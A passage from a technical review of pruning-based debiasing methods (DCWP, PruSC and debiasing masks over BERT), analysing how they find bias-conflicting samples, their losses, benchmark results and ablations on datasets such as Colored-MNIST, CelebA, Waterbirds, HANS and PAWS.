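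Park and colleagues also analyse why the spurious weights are large. Under an exponential loss with unlimited data, each spurious weight settles at $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ while the invariant weight keeps growing, so ordinary training eventually drives $\alpha_i$ to zero and removes the problem. But the invariant weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. For $D = 15$ and $p = 0.99$, each spurious weight settles at 2.30, so the invariant weight must exceed 34.5 to outweigh all of them. By the paper's equations, that takes about $3 \times 10^{25}$ units of time, where one unit corresponds to gradient steps whose sizes add up to 1. In a simulation with 15 spurious features and 500 epochs of training, the average ratio rose towards 1 as $p$ approached 0.99.

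### Letting a biased network point out the exceptions

To rebalance the data, DCWP needs to know which samples contradict the shortcut. It gets its guesses from a separate network that it trains to be as biased as possible, using generalized cross-entropy. Let $c$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss for one sample is

$$\frac{1 - c^q}{q},$$

with $q$ between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $c^q$, so samples that the network already finds easy have more influence. At $q = 0.7$, the value that Park and colleagues use, a sample with $c = 0.9$ has a factor of 0.93 and a sample with $c = 0.1$ a factor of 0.20. If the network picks up the shortcut early, bias-aligned samples soon become easy and dominate the rest of the training, and the bias-conflicting samples stay misclassified.

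After 2,000 training steps for digits or 10,000 for faces, DCWP puts the misclassified training samples in a set $S_{bc}$ and all others in $S_{ba}$. On Corrupted-CIFAR10, it instead combines the predictions from successive epochs to keep the network from memorising the exceptions.

Like BISE's guessed labels, these guesses depend on the network learning the shortcut first. Even then, the network can misclassify a sample for other reasons, such as a badly written digit or a wrong label. A bias-conflicting sample that the network has memorised will also be missing from $S_{bc}$.

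### Learning the mask and finetuning the rest

The remaining steps use a second, ordinary network:

1. Train the main network on the biased data for 10,000 steps with cross-entropy, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a logit $l_i$ with a starting value of 1.5, which corresponds to a keep-probability of 0.82. Train the logits for 2,000 steps, drawing one random mask per step with the Gumbel-sigmoid trick.
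3. Remove every weight whose logit is not above zero.
4. Finetune the surviving weights from their trained values.

The mask search minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\, \mathcal{L}_{bc} + \mathcal{L}_{ba} + \lambda_{\text{align}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1 \sum_i |l_i|.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{bc}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{ba}$ are the average cross-entropies on the two sets, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the contrastive loss, and the last term is the L1 penalty on the logits. The multipliers are $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 80$ and $\lambda_{\text{align}} = 0.05$, while $\lambda_1$ is $10^{-8}$ for digits and $10^{-9}$ for the other datasets.

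$\mathcal{L}_{bc}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{ba}$ are both averages, so the formula gives $S_{bc}$ 80/81 of the classification weight, or 98.8%, however small the set is. Park and colleagues implement it by oversampling $S_{bc}$ by a factor of 80. If that means drawing each image in $S_{bc}$ 80 times as often as each image outside it, the set's share is much lower. Their Colored-MNIST training set, in which a digit's colour predicts its identity, has 249 bias-conflicting and 54,751 bias-aligned images at ρ = 0.995. If $S_{bc}$ contained exactly the bias-conflicting images, it would make up about 27% of the draws.

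Park and colleagues think the network is unlikely to memorise the oversampled images, because its weights are frozen and every step uses a new random mask.

The alignment loss acts on the encoder's output. Let $z_i$ be that output for sample $i$, scaled to length 1. For a set $V$ and a set of possible partners $V^+$, let $V^+_i$ contain the partners with the same target label as sample $i$, excluding $i$ itself. The supervised contrastive loss is

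$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(V, V^+) = -\sum_{i \in V} \frac{1}{|V^+_i|} \sum_{j \in V^+_i} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j / \kappa)}{\sum_{a \in V,\, a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \kappa)},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. It falls when sample $i$ moves closer to its partners and further from the other members of $V$. With $S$ for the whole training set, DCWP uses

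$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(S_{bc}, S) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(S_{ba}, S_{bc}).$$

The part with $S_{bc}$ as its first set pulls each supposed exception towards all images of its class. The other part pulls bias-aligned images towards the supposed exceptions in their class and pushes bias-aligned images apart, even those in the same class.

The linear model shows what this is meant to correct. If an encoder preserves angles, two training samples of the same class have an expected cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) of

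$$\frac{1 + D(2p-1)^2}{D+1},$$

and a training sample and a test sample of the same class have one of $1/(D+1)$. For $D = 15$ and $p = 0.99$ these are 0.96 and 0.06. Samples that share a shortcut cluster tightly, and samples of the same class without it end up far away. A mask that removed all the spurious inputs would raise both values to 1.

Finetuning updates the weights using the same classification and alignment losses, so DCWP debiases the network first through the mask and then through ordinary training.

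### Results

Park and colleagues compare DCWP with a vanilla model, their own reproduction of Modular Risk Minimization (MRM) and several methods that don't prune. Of the methods that don't prune, DisEnt and EnD most often come second. DisEnt trains on new combinations of features from different images and needs no bias labels, while EnD needs one for each training sample. The table gives unbiased accuracy (%) over four random seeds, except for Biased FFHQ, where it gives accuracy on the bias-conflicting test images.

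| Dataset | ρ | Vanilla | MRM | Second-best method | DCWP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored-MNIST | 0.995 | 62.36 | 60.98 | 86.74 (DisEnt) | 93.41 |
| Colored-MNIST | 0.99 | 81.73 | 80.42 | 94.98 (EnD) | 95.98 |
| Colored-MNIST | 0.98 | 89.33 | 89.31 | 97.01 (EnD) | 97.16 |
| Colored-MNIST | 0.95 | 95.22 | 95.23 | 98.00 (EnD) | 98.02 |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10 | 0.995 | 22.02 | 23.92 | 27.86 (DisEnt) | 35.90 |
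| Corrupted-CIFAR10 | 0.99 | 28.00 | 27.77 | 34.62 (DisEnt) | 41.56 |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10 | 0.98 | 34.63 | 33.53 | 41.95 (DisEnt) | 49.01 |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10 | 0.95 | 45.66 | 47.00 | 49.15 (DisEnt) | 56.17 |
| Biased FFHQ | 0.995 | 52.25 | 54.75 | 59.80 (EnD) | 60.35 |

On the digits, the lead over the second-best method is almost seven points at the highest bias rate and disappears at the lowest. On Corrupted-CIFAR10, the lead is seven or eight points at every bias rate, though at ρ = 0.995 the finetuned network still misclassifies almost two thirds of the test images.

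MRM scores within about 2.5 points of the vanilla model in every row, and sometimes below it. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument about average scores, since MRM learns its mask with plain cross-entropy on the biased data. Bias-conflicting images are also much rarer here than in the object experiments where Zhang and colleagues saw gains.

Biased FFHQ is a set of portraits in which the task is to tell people aged 10 to 29 from people aged 40 to 59, and gender is the shortcut. The training set has 19,104 young women and older men but only 96 young men and older women. DCWP has the best accuracy in the comparison on the bias-conflicting faces, at 60.35%, but EnD is only half a point behind and guessing would score 50%.

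On CelebA, DCWP raises worst-group accuracy from the vanilla model's 47.02% to 79.30%, while average accuracy falls from 97.80% to 94.50%. JTT ("just train twice") comes closest, with a worst-group accuracy of 76.80%. It also collects the samples an initial network gets wrong, then retrains with extra weight on them. JTT doesn't prune, so most of the worst-group improvement doesn't require a mask.

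### How much the mask contributes

The ablation on Colored-MNIST at ρ = 0.99 helps separate the effect of the mask from that of the finetuning. For this experiment, Park and colleagues chose an optimiser that gives a much weaker vanilla model.

| Mask | Extra weight on supposed exceptions | Alignment loss | Unbiased accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No | 43.10 |
| Yes | Only while learning the mask | No | 50.29 |
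| No | Yes | No | 73.20 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 79.28 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 84.79 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 87.96 |

Finetuning the intact network with the debiasing losses raises accuracy by 36.2 points. Pruning before finetuning adds another 8.7 points, about a fifth of the total gain. When an ordinary loss replaces the debiasing losses after pruning, the mask adds 7.2 points. The mask matters more on CelebA, where finetuning without pruning raises worst-group accuracy from 47.02% to 67.85%, and adding the mask raises it to 79.30%.

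These comparisons still don't show whether the learned mask helps because of which weights it removes. Removing most of the weights, whichever they were, could make the debiasing losses more effective by making exceptions harder to memorise. The nearest equivalent to the random masks of Zhang and colleagues is GraSP, a standard method that prunes before training. With 90% of the weights removed, it scored 44.21% on Corrupted-CIFAR10 at ρ = 0.95, slightly below the full network's 45.66%. But GraSP is not a debiasing method, so this result shows only that sparsity doesn't help by itself. A more informative control would apply a random mask and then DCWP's finetuning.

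None of the tables reports the masked network's accuracy before finetuning. For Colored-MNIST at ρ = 0.995, the paper plots the encoder's outputs for unbiased test images using t-SNE, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In the vanilla model, the outputs group by colour. After pruning, with every surviving weight unchanged, they group by digit, and finetuning improves the grouping further. The mask evidently changes what the encoder emphasises, but the plot doesn't show how many digits the masked network would classify correctly.

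On Corrupted-CIFAR10 at ρ = 0.995, De Moura Matos and colleagues measured 21.94% for BISE's mask before finetuning, no better than their vanilla model's 22.03%, and 34.18% after. The latter is close to DCWP's 35.90%, so DCWP's accuracy at this bias rate could also come largely from new training. Yet the structured masks of Nahon and colleagues, learned from balanced images, reached 52.02% at the same bias rate without finetuning, compared with 20.50% for their vanilla model. A frozen network of this type can apparently do much better than either BISE or DCWP does with biased data.

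Finetuning the trained weights also works better than resetting them and retraining. Park and colleagues learned a mask with the DCWP losses, reset the surviving weights to their initial values as in MRM, and retrained them for 3,000 steps on Colored-MNIST. The retrained subnetwork clearly beat the vanilla model, so a debiasing mask does help lottery-ticket style retraining. But it did worse than DCWP, which used 2,000 steps of initial training and 1,000 of finetuning.

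### How accurate the guesses are

Park and colleagues measure the precision and recall of the guessed set $S_{bc}$ on two datasets. Precision is the share of $S_{bc}$ that is bias-conflicting, and recall is the share of all bias-conflicting training samples that $S_{bc}$ contains. They also try a simpler way to guess, using an ordinary network whose training stops early.

| Dataset | Source of guesses | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Unbiased accuracy (%) |
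| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.99 | Predictions combined over epochs | 85.97 | 74.89 | 41.56 |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.99 | Early-stopped network | 19.71 | 79.53 | 36.21 |
| Biased FFHQ, ρ = 0.995 | Generalized cross-entropy | 30.61 | 31.25 | 79.60 |
| Biased FFHQ, ρ = 0.995 | Early-stopped network | 20.18 | 28.39 | 78.20 |

Corrupted-CIFAR10 has 442 bias-conflicting training images at this bias rate. The better source finds about 331 of them and wrongly includes about 54 bias-aligned images. The early-stopped network finds slightly more, about 352, but wrongly includes over 1,400. Using it instead lowers accuracy by more than five points, although accuracy stays above DisEnt's 34.62%.

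On Biased FFHQ, the biased network picks out only about 30 of the 96 exceptions, and its set also includes roughly 68 young women and older men who fit the shortcut. Park and colleagues conclude from such results that DCWP tolerates a small and unreliable set. One reason is that 31% of the faces in this set still contradict the shortcut, compared with 0.5% of the training data.

Although $S_{bc}$ is enriched in bias-conflicting samples, upweighting it does not balance Biased FFHQ. If $S_{bc}$ gets 98.8% of the weight, as in the printed formula, only about 30% of the total weight falls on bias-conflicting faces. Gender still matches age for the other 70%, so by the paper's theory, the network still benefits from keeping the parameters that detect gender. On Corrupted-CIFAR10 with the better guesses, the bias-conflicting share is about 85%, close to the 90% that random corruptions would give.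 This may be part of why DCWP beats its competitors by a wide margin there and by very little on Biased FFHQ.

DCWP also uses more knowledge of the bias than its training procedure suggests. For finetuning on Colored-MNIST and Corrupted-CIFAR10, Park and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ to 10, 30, 50 or 80 depending on the bias rate, with the smallest value for the most biased data. Someone whose data has no bias labels wouldn't know that rate. On Biased FFHQ, they select the model with the best unbiased accuracy, and calculating that accuracy requires gender labels. DCWP's accuracy might fall without those labels, as Idrissi and colleagues found for other methods, and it beats EnD on this dataset by only 0.55 points.

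## Using clusters in the network's own representations: PruSC

Park and colleagues find bias-conflicting samples from a biased network's mistakes, but a network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes very few. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of spuriousity*, look for these samples in the network's internal representations instead. Their method, Pruning Spurious Correlations (PruSC), clusters the training samples by how the vanilla model represents them and uses the clusters in place of bias labels, so it needs no group labels for training. Le and colleagues say it needs none for validation either. PruSC raises worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 49.7% to 89.7%, but it depends heavily on finetuning. In their ablation, the masked network does worse than the vanilla model until they finetune it.

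### From clusters to a less biased subset

PruSC assumes that a network which relies on a shortcut places samples with the same bias attribute close together in the output of its penultimate layer, the vector that the final classifier reads. This could remain true at zero training loss, when there are no misclassified samples left to find. The method has six steps:

1. Run all training samples through the vanilla model and sort the resulting vectors into eight clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres.
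2. Call a cluster dominated by a class if at least 90% of its samples belong to that class, and neutral otherwise.
3. Collect the hard cases, which are samples in a cluster that another class dominates.
4. Build a subset with equally many samples from each class, typically 10% of the training data in total. For each class, take all its hard cases first, then draw the rest evenly from the neutral clusters and the clusters that the class dominates.
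5. Freeze the weights and learn a mask on this subset.
6. Finetune the surviving weights on the same subset with cross-entropy, for two to five epochs.

The CelebA training set of Le and colleagues has 18,417 blond women, 1,102 blond men, 1,558 dark-haired women and 53,483 dark-haired men. If the clusters followed gender exactly, all 2,660 bias-conflicting photographs (the blond men and dark-haired women) would be hard cases and enter a subset of 7,456, and the bias rate would fall from 0.96 in the full set to 0.64 in the subset. If the clusters followed hair colour exactly, there would be no hard cases and the subset's bias rate would stay at about 0.96.

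### Which faces attract and which repel

The mask search uses the Gumbel-sigmoid method and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}.$$

The first two terms are the cross-entropy loss and the sparsity penalty of Csordás and colleagues. The third is a contrastive loss that compares randomly chosen samples, called anchors, with other samples. An anchor's positives are samples of the same class from different clusters. Its negatives are samples from its own cluster, whatever their class. Samples that differ from the anchor in both class and cluster play no part. For an anchor with representation $z$, positives $z_1^+, \dots, z_P^+$ and negatives $z_1^-, \dots, z_N^-$, the loss is

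$$-\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z_i^+/\kappa)}{\sum_{p=1}^{P} \exp(z \cdot z_p^+/\kappa) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \exp(z \cdot z_n^-/\kappa)}.$$

Suppose the anchor is a blond woman and the clusters follow gender. The similarity of two faces is 0.4 times their agreement in hair colour plus 0.6 times their agreement in gender, where agreement is +1 or −1. These are the other four faces in an invented batch.

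| Face | Role in PruSC | Role in ordinary contrastive learning | Similarity to anchor | Similarity with gender pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blond woman | Negative | Positive | 1 | 1 |
| Dark-haired woman | Negative | Negative | 0.2 | −1 |
| Blond man | Positive | Positive | −0.2 | 1 |
| Dark-haired man | None | Negative | −1 | −1 |

With $\kappa = 1$, PruSC's loss for this anchor is 1.76. Pruning the gender feature lowers it to 0.76, and pruning the hair feature raises it to 2.76. The loss therefore strongly favours a mask that removes gender and keeps hair colour.

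Ordinary supervised contrastive learning ignores the clusters and treats every blond face as a positive. In the training set, 94% of blond people are women, so nearly all of a blond woman's positives are also women. In the same invented model, with faces in the training set's proportions, pruning gender lowers the ordinary loss by only about 0.06. If a real network detects gender more reliably than hair colour, keeping gender could make the classes tighter and give a lower ordinary loss than pruning it.

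Le and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the samples on CelebA. PruSC's choice gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.7%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary supervised contrastive learning, although the ordinary method had slightly higher average accuracy (92.2% against 91.0%). A third version, which reached 73.1% worst-group accuracy, kept PruSC's positives but took negatives only from the anchor's cluster, using samples of a different class from the anchor. They explain that such negatives are scarce when almost all the samples in a cluster have the same class, as in the example, where only 8% of the women have dark hair.

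### Faces, skin lesions and birds

Besides CelebA, Le and colleagues use ISIC and Waterbirds. ISIC is a collection of skin images, and the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images.

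The table gives average and worst-group accuracy (%). Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on group-balanced data. DFR-class retrains the last layer on PruSC's subset instead. SPARE, the method in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), clusters a network's outputs early in training and then balances the clusters by sampling.

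| Method | Group labels | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla | None | 90.1 / 49.7 | 86.9 / 34.4 | 91.5 / 74.9 |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 93.0 / 88.7 | 87.7 / 59.0 | 90.3 / 87.0 |
| DFR | Training and validation | 91.3 / 88.3 | 87.4 / 77.7 | 93.7 / 91.5 |
| SPARE | Validation | 91.1 / 90.3 | – | 96.2 / 91.6 |
| DCWP | None | 88.9 / 73.2 | 86.4 / 45.1 | 82.2 / 66.4 |
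| DFR-class | None | 84.9 / 67.7 | 74.1 / 48.8 | 91.0 / 75.5 |
| PruSC | None | 91.0 / 89.7 | 86.1 / 75.1 | 89.4 / 82.5 |

On all three datasets, PruSC has the highest worst-group accuracy among methods that don't use group labels. On CelebA, it roughly matches the methods that do.

The ISIC result is the most surprising because the training set contains no malignant lesion with a patch. Le and colleagues digitally added patches to malignant test images. They also included such images in the training data for GroupDRO and DFR, but not for PruSC. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* argues that methods without bias labels implicitly assume that every group occurs in the training data. PruSC's 41-point gain with one group missing is an exception. A plausible reason is that patched and unpatched benign lesions fall into different clusters. The contrastive loss would then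 pull them together, which would favor a mask that removes patch detectors even though no malignant training image has a patch.

PruSC helps much less on Waterbirds, where it raises worst-group accuracy by under eight points and lowers average accuracy by two. Le and colleagues suggest that the pruned connections may have carried information that the task needs. The small subset may also be part of the reason. A tenth of the training set is about 480 images, and the full set has only 56 waterbirds on land.

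Some of these comparisons are uneven. The CelebA training set used for PruSC has 1,558 dark-haired women, while the standard one has 71,629. The figures for SPARE come from its own paper, which probably used the standard set. The vanilla model was about 99% accurate on its training data, so Le and colleagues took DCWP's misclassified samples from earlier checkpoints. Park and colleagues had found that such checkpoints gave less accurate guesses than their own method.

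### What the mask adds to finetuning

An ablation on CelebA with a smaller network, ResNet-18, separates the parts of the method. The first row is the vanilla model.

| Mask | Contrastive loss in mask search | Finetuning on the subset | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Unbiased accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | None | 50.2 | 81.6 |
| Learned | Yes | None | 43.7 | 74.4 |
| Learned | No | Cross-entropy | 41.8 | 73.9 |
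| None | – | Cross-entropy | 78.9 | 87.2 |
| None | – | Cross-entropy, last layer only | 79.5 | 85.5 |
| Learned | Yes | Cross-entropy and contrastive | 67.7 | 80.4 |
| Learned | Yes | Cross-entropy | 89.6 | 90.5 |

Finetuning the intact network raises worst-group accuracy by 28.7 points, and learning a mask first adds another 10.7. Most of the gain comes from new training on a better-balanced subset. The as-is subnetwork in the second row is less accurate than the vanilla model on both measures, so it doesn't support Le and colleagues' conclusion that a fully trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only invariant features.

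The mask still affects how well finetuning works. With the same finetuning, a mask learned with the contrastive loss does 48 points better than one learned without it, so pruning alone does not produce the gain. Le and colleagues had justified pruning partly by a result on a toy dataset, where a network trained with random halves of its weights switched off relied less on the shortcut. It is unclear why the mask learned without the contrastive loss does so badly on CelebA, given how well finetuning on the same subset works for the intact network.

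The contrastive loss seems to help only while the weights are frozen. Adding it to the finetuning lowers worst-group accuracy by 22 points. This may be because the loss also pushes apart faces with the same hair colour, and finetuning the weights can separate them much further than a mask can.

Le and colleagues also varied the share of weights they removed. Average accuracy on CelebA barely changed while that share was below 70%. Worst-group accuracy varied more and was highest with around 40% to 50% of the weights removed. Beyond 70%, both measures dropped and the network no longer predicted accurately.

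### How closely the clusters follow gender

To test their premise, Le and colleagues measured the purity of the CelebA clusters, the share of photographs that match their cluster's most common hair colour, or its most common gender.

| Purity (%) by | 4 clusters | 8 clusters | 16 clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hair colour | 95.55 | 97.01 | 97.00 |
| Gender | 96.48 | 97.32 | 97.80 |

They take the higher gender purity as evidence that the clusters follow gender, the shortcut, more than hair colour, the class. But hair colour predicts gender for 96.4% of these training photographs, so clusters that followed hair colour perfectly would also have a gender purity of 96.4%.

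The bias-conflicting photographs, which show blond men and dark-haired women, are more informative. If each cluster's majority is either blond women or dark-haired men, everyone in these photographs matches their cluster's majority in either gender or hair colour, but not both. With eight clusters, the two purities then imply that about 54% match by gender and 46% by hair colour. With four or sixteen clusters, a little over 60% match by gender. The clusters therefore follow gender only slightly more than hair colour.

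Even such clusters help find bias-conflicting photographs. By the same calculation, about 65% of the photographs whose hair colour differs from their cluster's majority are bias-conflicting, compared with 3.6% of the training set.

This test also doesn't cover the case of zero training loss. The network's training accuracy was 95%, so it still misclassified thousands of photographs. When a network makes no training errors, its final layer can separate the classes with a flat boundary, and the clusters may follow the class more closely. PruSC would then find fewer hard cases. But its results with a vanilla model at about 99% training accuracy suggest that enough hard cases remain at that level.

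The premise holds better for a simple shortcut. In *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) used digits in two colours, where colour matched the label for 85% of the training images and a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The clusters were 99.99% pure by colour and 85.13% pure by class. Colour predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, so training would favour representations organised by colour. Ordinary training on a cluster-balanced subset, without any pruning, raised test accuracy from 16.9% to 65.7%. A network trained on grey images reached 72.7%. Le, Seifert and Schlötterer only hypothesise that clusters behave the same way with more complex shortcuts.

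*SAGE* (2026) clusters features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and finds that the clusters match known shortcuts imperfectly. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs photographed with different objects such as sofas and bikes, the clusters may partly reflect visible differences between the animals instead of the background. CLIP was not trained on the biased task, so its features may reflect the shortcut less than a vanilla model's would, but PruSC's clusters could have the same problem.

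The clusters might also follow a harmless attribute, such as whether a person is smiling. The contrastive loss would then mix smiling and unsmiling faces within each hair colour, but it wouldn't specifically push the mask to remove gender. If the clusters followed an attribute that helped with the task, such as the exact shade of hair, the mask could remove useful information. Le and colleagues don't test either case directly.

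Le and colleagues also test replacing the clusters with true gender labels, using a subset with equally many photographs from each group. Worst-group accuracy is then 84.8%, almost five points lower than with clusters. It is 64.9% with groups based on an early-stopped network's errors. If clusters helped only as guesses at gender, the true labels should do at least as well. Le and colleagues think clusters suit the contrastive loss better because both depend on distances between representations. They also kept the original method's settings, which may not suit two large groups.

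### Several attributes at once

PruSC doesn't require knowing how many shortcuts there are, so Le and colleagues evaluated one pruned network on groups defined by other CelebA attributes. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for groups defined by hair colour combined with each attribute in turn.

| Attribute | Vanilla | GroupDRO | PruSC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male | 50.2 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
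| No beard | 37.5 | 85.9 | 89.6 |
| Heavy make-up | 79.6 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| Wearing lipstick | 79.4 | 89.6 | 88.7 |
| Pale skin | 83.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| Young | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.4 |

The six shortcuts are not independent. Beards, make-up and lipstick are closely tied to gender, so a network that relies less on gender should improve on all of them. GroupDRO also improves on these attributes, presumably with groups based on gender alone. The largest gain is on beards, where the starting figure comes from only 64 test photographs of blond people with beards.

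Age is less tied to gender, and PruSC lowers accuracy on older people without blond hair to 81.4%, from the vanilla model's 90.9%. GroupDRO and DFR also lose accuracy on this group, possibly because grey hair is easy to confuse with blond.

PruSC also makes accuracy more equal across groups partly by doing worse on the easy ones. Accuracy rises from 50.2% to 91.2% on blond men and from 78.5% to 90.5% on dark-haired women. But it falls from 98.9% to 89.6% on blond women and from 98.9% to 90.8% on dark-haired men.

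### Choosing the settings without group labels

Without group labels, a user still has to choose the number of clusters and the share of weights to remove. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use group information to select the final model, including those designed to work without it. Le and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using eight clusters and removing about half the weights on all three datasets. They report that the number of clusters isn't critical as long as it is large enough.

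Their evidence for these defaults does depend on group labels, because they judge the pruning ratio by worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Average accuracy would be a poor substitute, since it hardly changes until 70% of the weights have been pruned. A user could apply the defaults to a new dataset without group labels, but could not check whether they suit it. A poor fit may explain the weak result on Waterbirds.

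## Masks over language models that rely on word-overlap and similar shortcuts

Every experiment so far used images, except BISE's test on CivilComments. Text has its own shortcuts, which a program can often measure, for example by counting the words two sentences share. *Debiasing Masks* (Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) and *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) learned masks over BERT models that relied on such shortcuts. On sentence pairs built to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, masking frozen weights helped almost as much as retraining the whole network with a similar loss, and sometimes slightly more. The masked models still made many mistakes on those pairs, unless the mask search had used pairs of the same kind.

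### Challenge sets for language inference

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI, a standard training set for this task, has 392,702 sentence pairs. In MNLI, high word overlap between premise and hypothesis often goes with entailment, and negation words such as "not" often go with contradiction. A model that relies on overlap will conclude from "The nurse called the pilot" that the pilot called the nurse.

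Ordinary test data contains the same correlations, so researchers test models on challenge sets where the shortcut fails. Both papers use the three sets in this table.

| Training set | Task | Shortcut | Challenge set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | Shared words suggest entailment | HANS |
| QQP | Decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates | Shared words suggest duplicates | PAWS |
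| FEVER | Decide whether evidence supports a claim | The wording of the claim suggests the answer | FEVER-Symmetric |

HANS has 30,000 evaluation pairs with high word overlap, and half of them are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. Overall accuracy alone is also a poor measure of performance on the harder half, the non-entailments. Meissner and colleagues' ordinary BERT model scores 61.97%, but if it gets every entailment right, it gets only 24% of the other pairs right.

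These shortcuts still appear in recent tests. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns in MNLI, then edited the patterns out of sentences and measured how a classifier's predictions changed. Of the ten patterns tested, which included word overlap and negation, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by contradiction patterns that BERT used, although both had trained on MNLI, so a correlation in the training data isn't enough to show that a model relies on it.

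### Learning from a weaker model's mistakes

Meissner and colleagues start from BERT-base that they have already finetuned on the task. They freeze its weights and learn a mask with a loss that gives less influence to examples a shortcut can solve. To find those examples, they train a separate bias model, which they expect to learn little except shortcuts. They try two weak models for this purpose:

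- The undertrained model is an ordinary BERT-base that sees only 2,000 MNLI pairs, or 500 examples for the other tasks.
- The underparameterised model is BERT-Tiny, which has two small layers and trains on the whole training set.

Neither needs a description of the shortcut. Like DCWP's biased network, they identify exceptions through their mistakes.

Let $\beta$ be the probability that the bias model gives to the correct label, and $p_c$ the probability that the masked BERT gives to it. The reweighted loss for one example, as Liu and colleagues write it, is

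$$-(1-\beta)\log p_c.$$

Each example's weight is one minus the probability that the weak model assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.1. Examples that the weak model gets wrong therefore count most, and an example is excluded only if the weak model is completely certain of the right answer.

The mask covers individual weights in all of BERT's transformer layers but leaves the word embeddings and the final classifier intact. Meissner and colleagues learn it with movement pruning, which originally trains the weights together with a score for each one and keeps weights that move away from zero. Here the weights are frozen, so a score rises when gradient descent would have moved its weight away from zero and falls when it would have moved the weight towards zero. The search removes weights whose scores are below a threshold, and a penalty keeps the scores from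 all rising above it. The search runs for 12 epochs, which the researchers list as a drawback.

### Masks compared with retraining

The table shows percentages averaged over five random seeds. "Retrained" means that all of BERT's weights were trained with a debiasing loss. The negation set contains MNLI pairs that are entailments despite a negation word in the hypothesis.

| Method and bias model | MNLI | HANS | Negation | QQP | PAWS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
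| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary BERT | 84.38 | 61.97 | 78.47 | 92.07 | 44.28 | 85.67 | 64.08 |
| Mask, ordinary loss | 83.15 | 64.16 | 77.87 | 90.91 | 37.61 | 84.71 | 63.26 |
| Retrained, undertrained | 81.02 | 67.06 | 74.82 | – | – | 86.54 | 65.06 |
| Mask, undertrained | 81.85 | 68.69 | 75.58 | – | – | 84.55 | 64.85 |
| Retrained, underparameterised | 83.03 | 67.75 | 72.36 | 88.79 | 43.50 | 85.70 | 65.79 |
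| Mask, underparameterised | 82.24 | 67.86 | 73.95 | 89.61 | 44.34 | 84.96 | 63.37 |
| Mask, hypothesis-only | 82.87 | 64.26 | 79.03 | – | – | – | – |

The better mask scores 6.7 points higher than ordinary BERT on HANS and 2.5 points lower on MNLI. It also beats its retrained counterpart by 1.6 points on HANS, but the difference may be noise. Meissner and colleagues don't report variation across runs, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments on larger models, HANS accuracy usually varies by 0.6 to 2.4 points from run to run. A mask learned with the ordinary loss gains about two points on HANS and loses almost seven on PAWS, so pruning alone doesn't account for the debiasing.

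The results are weaker on the other two tasks. On FEVER-Symmetric, one mask gains less than a point and the other loses about as much, while retraining gains one or two points. On PAWS, the mask raises accuracy on pairs that are not paraphrases from 23.37% to 28.56%. But overall PAWS accuracy hardly changes, so the mask must have made BERT worse at recognising real paraphrases.

The masks from both weak models also lower accuracy on the negation set, by 2.9 and 4.5 points. This could mean that the masked BERT relies more on negation once it relies less on overlap, as happened with the two background colours in Multi-Color MNIST. A simpler explanation is that the masked model predicts "entailment" less often, which would lower its accuracy on this set however it treats negation, because every pair in the set is an entailment.

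To target negation, Meissner and colleagues used a bias model that reads only the hypothesis, so it can't detect overlap but can learn that "not" suggests contradiction. For this mask they replaced the reweighted loss with product of experts, which Liu and colleagues also use. The mask improves on ordinary BERT by 0.56 points on the negation set, and its HANS score is about the same as that of the mask learned with the ordinary loss. The choice of bias model evidently affects what the mask does, though the improvement on negation is very small.

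### Which weights the mask removes

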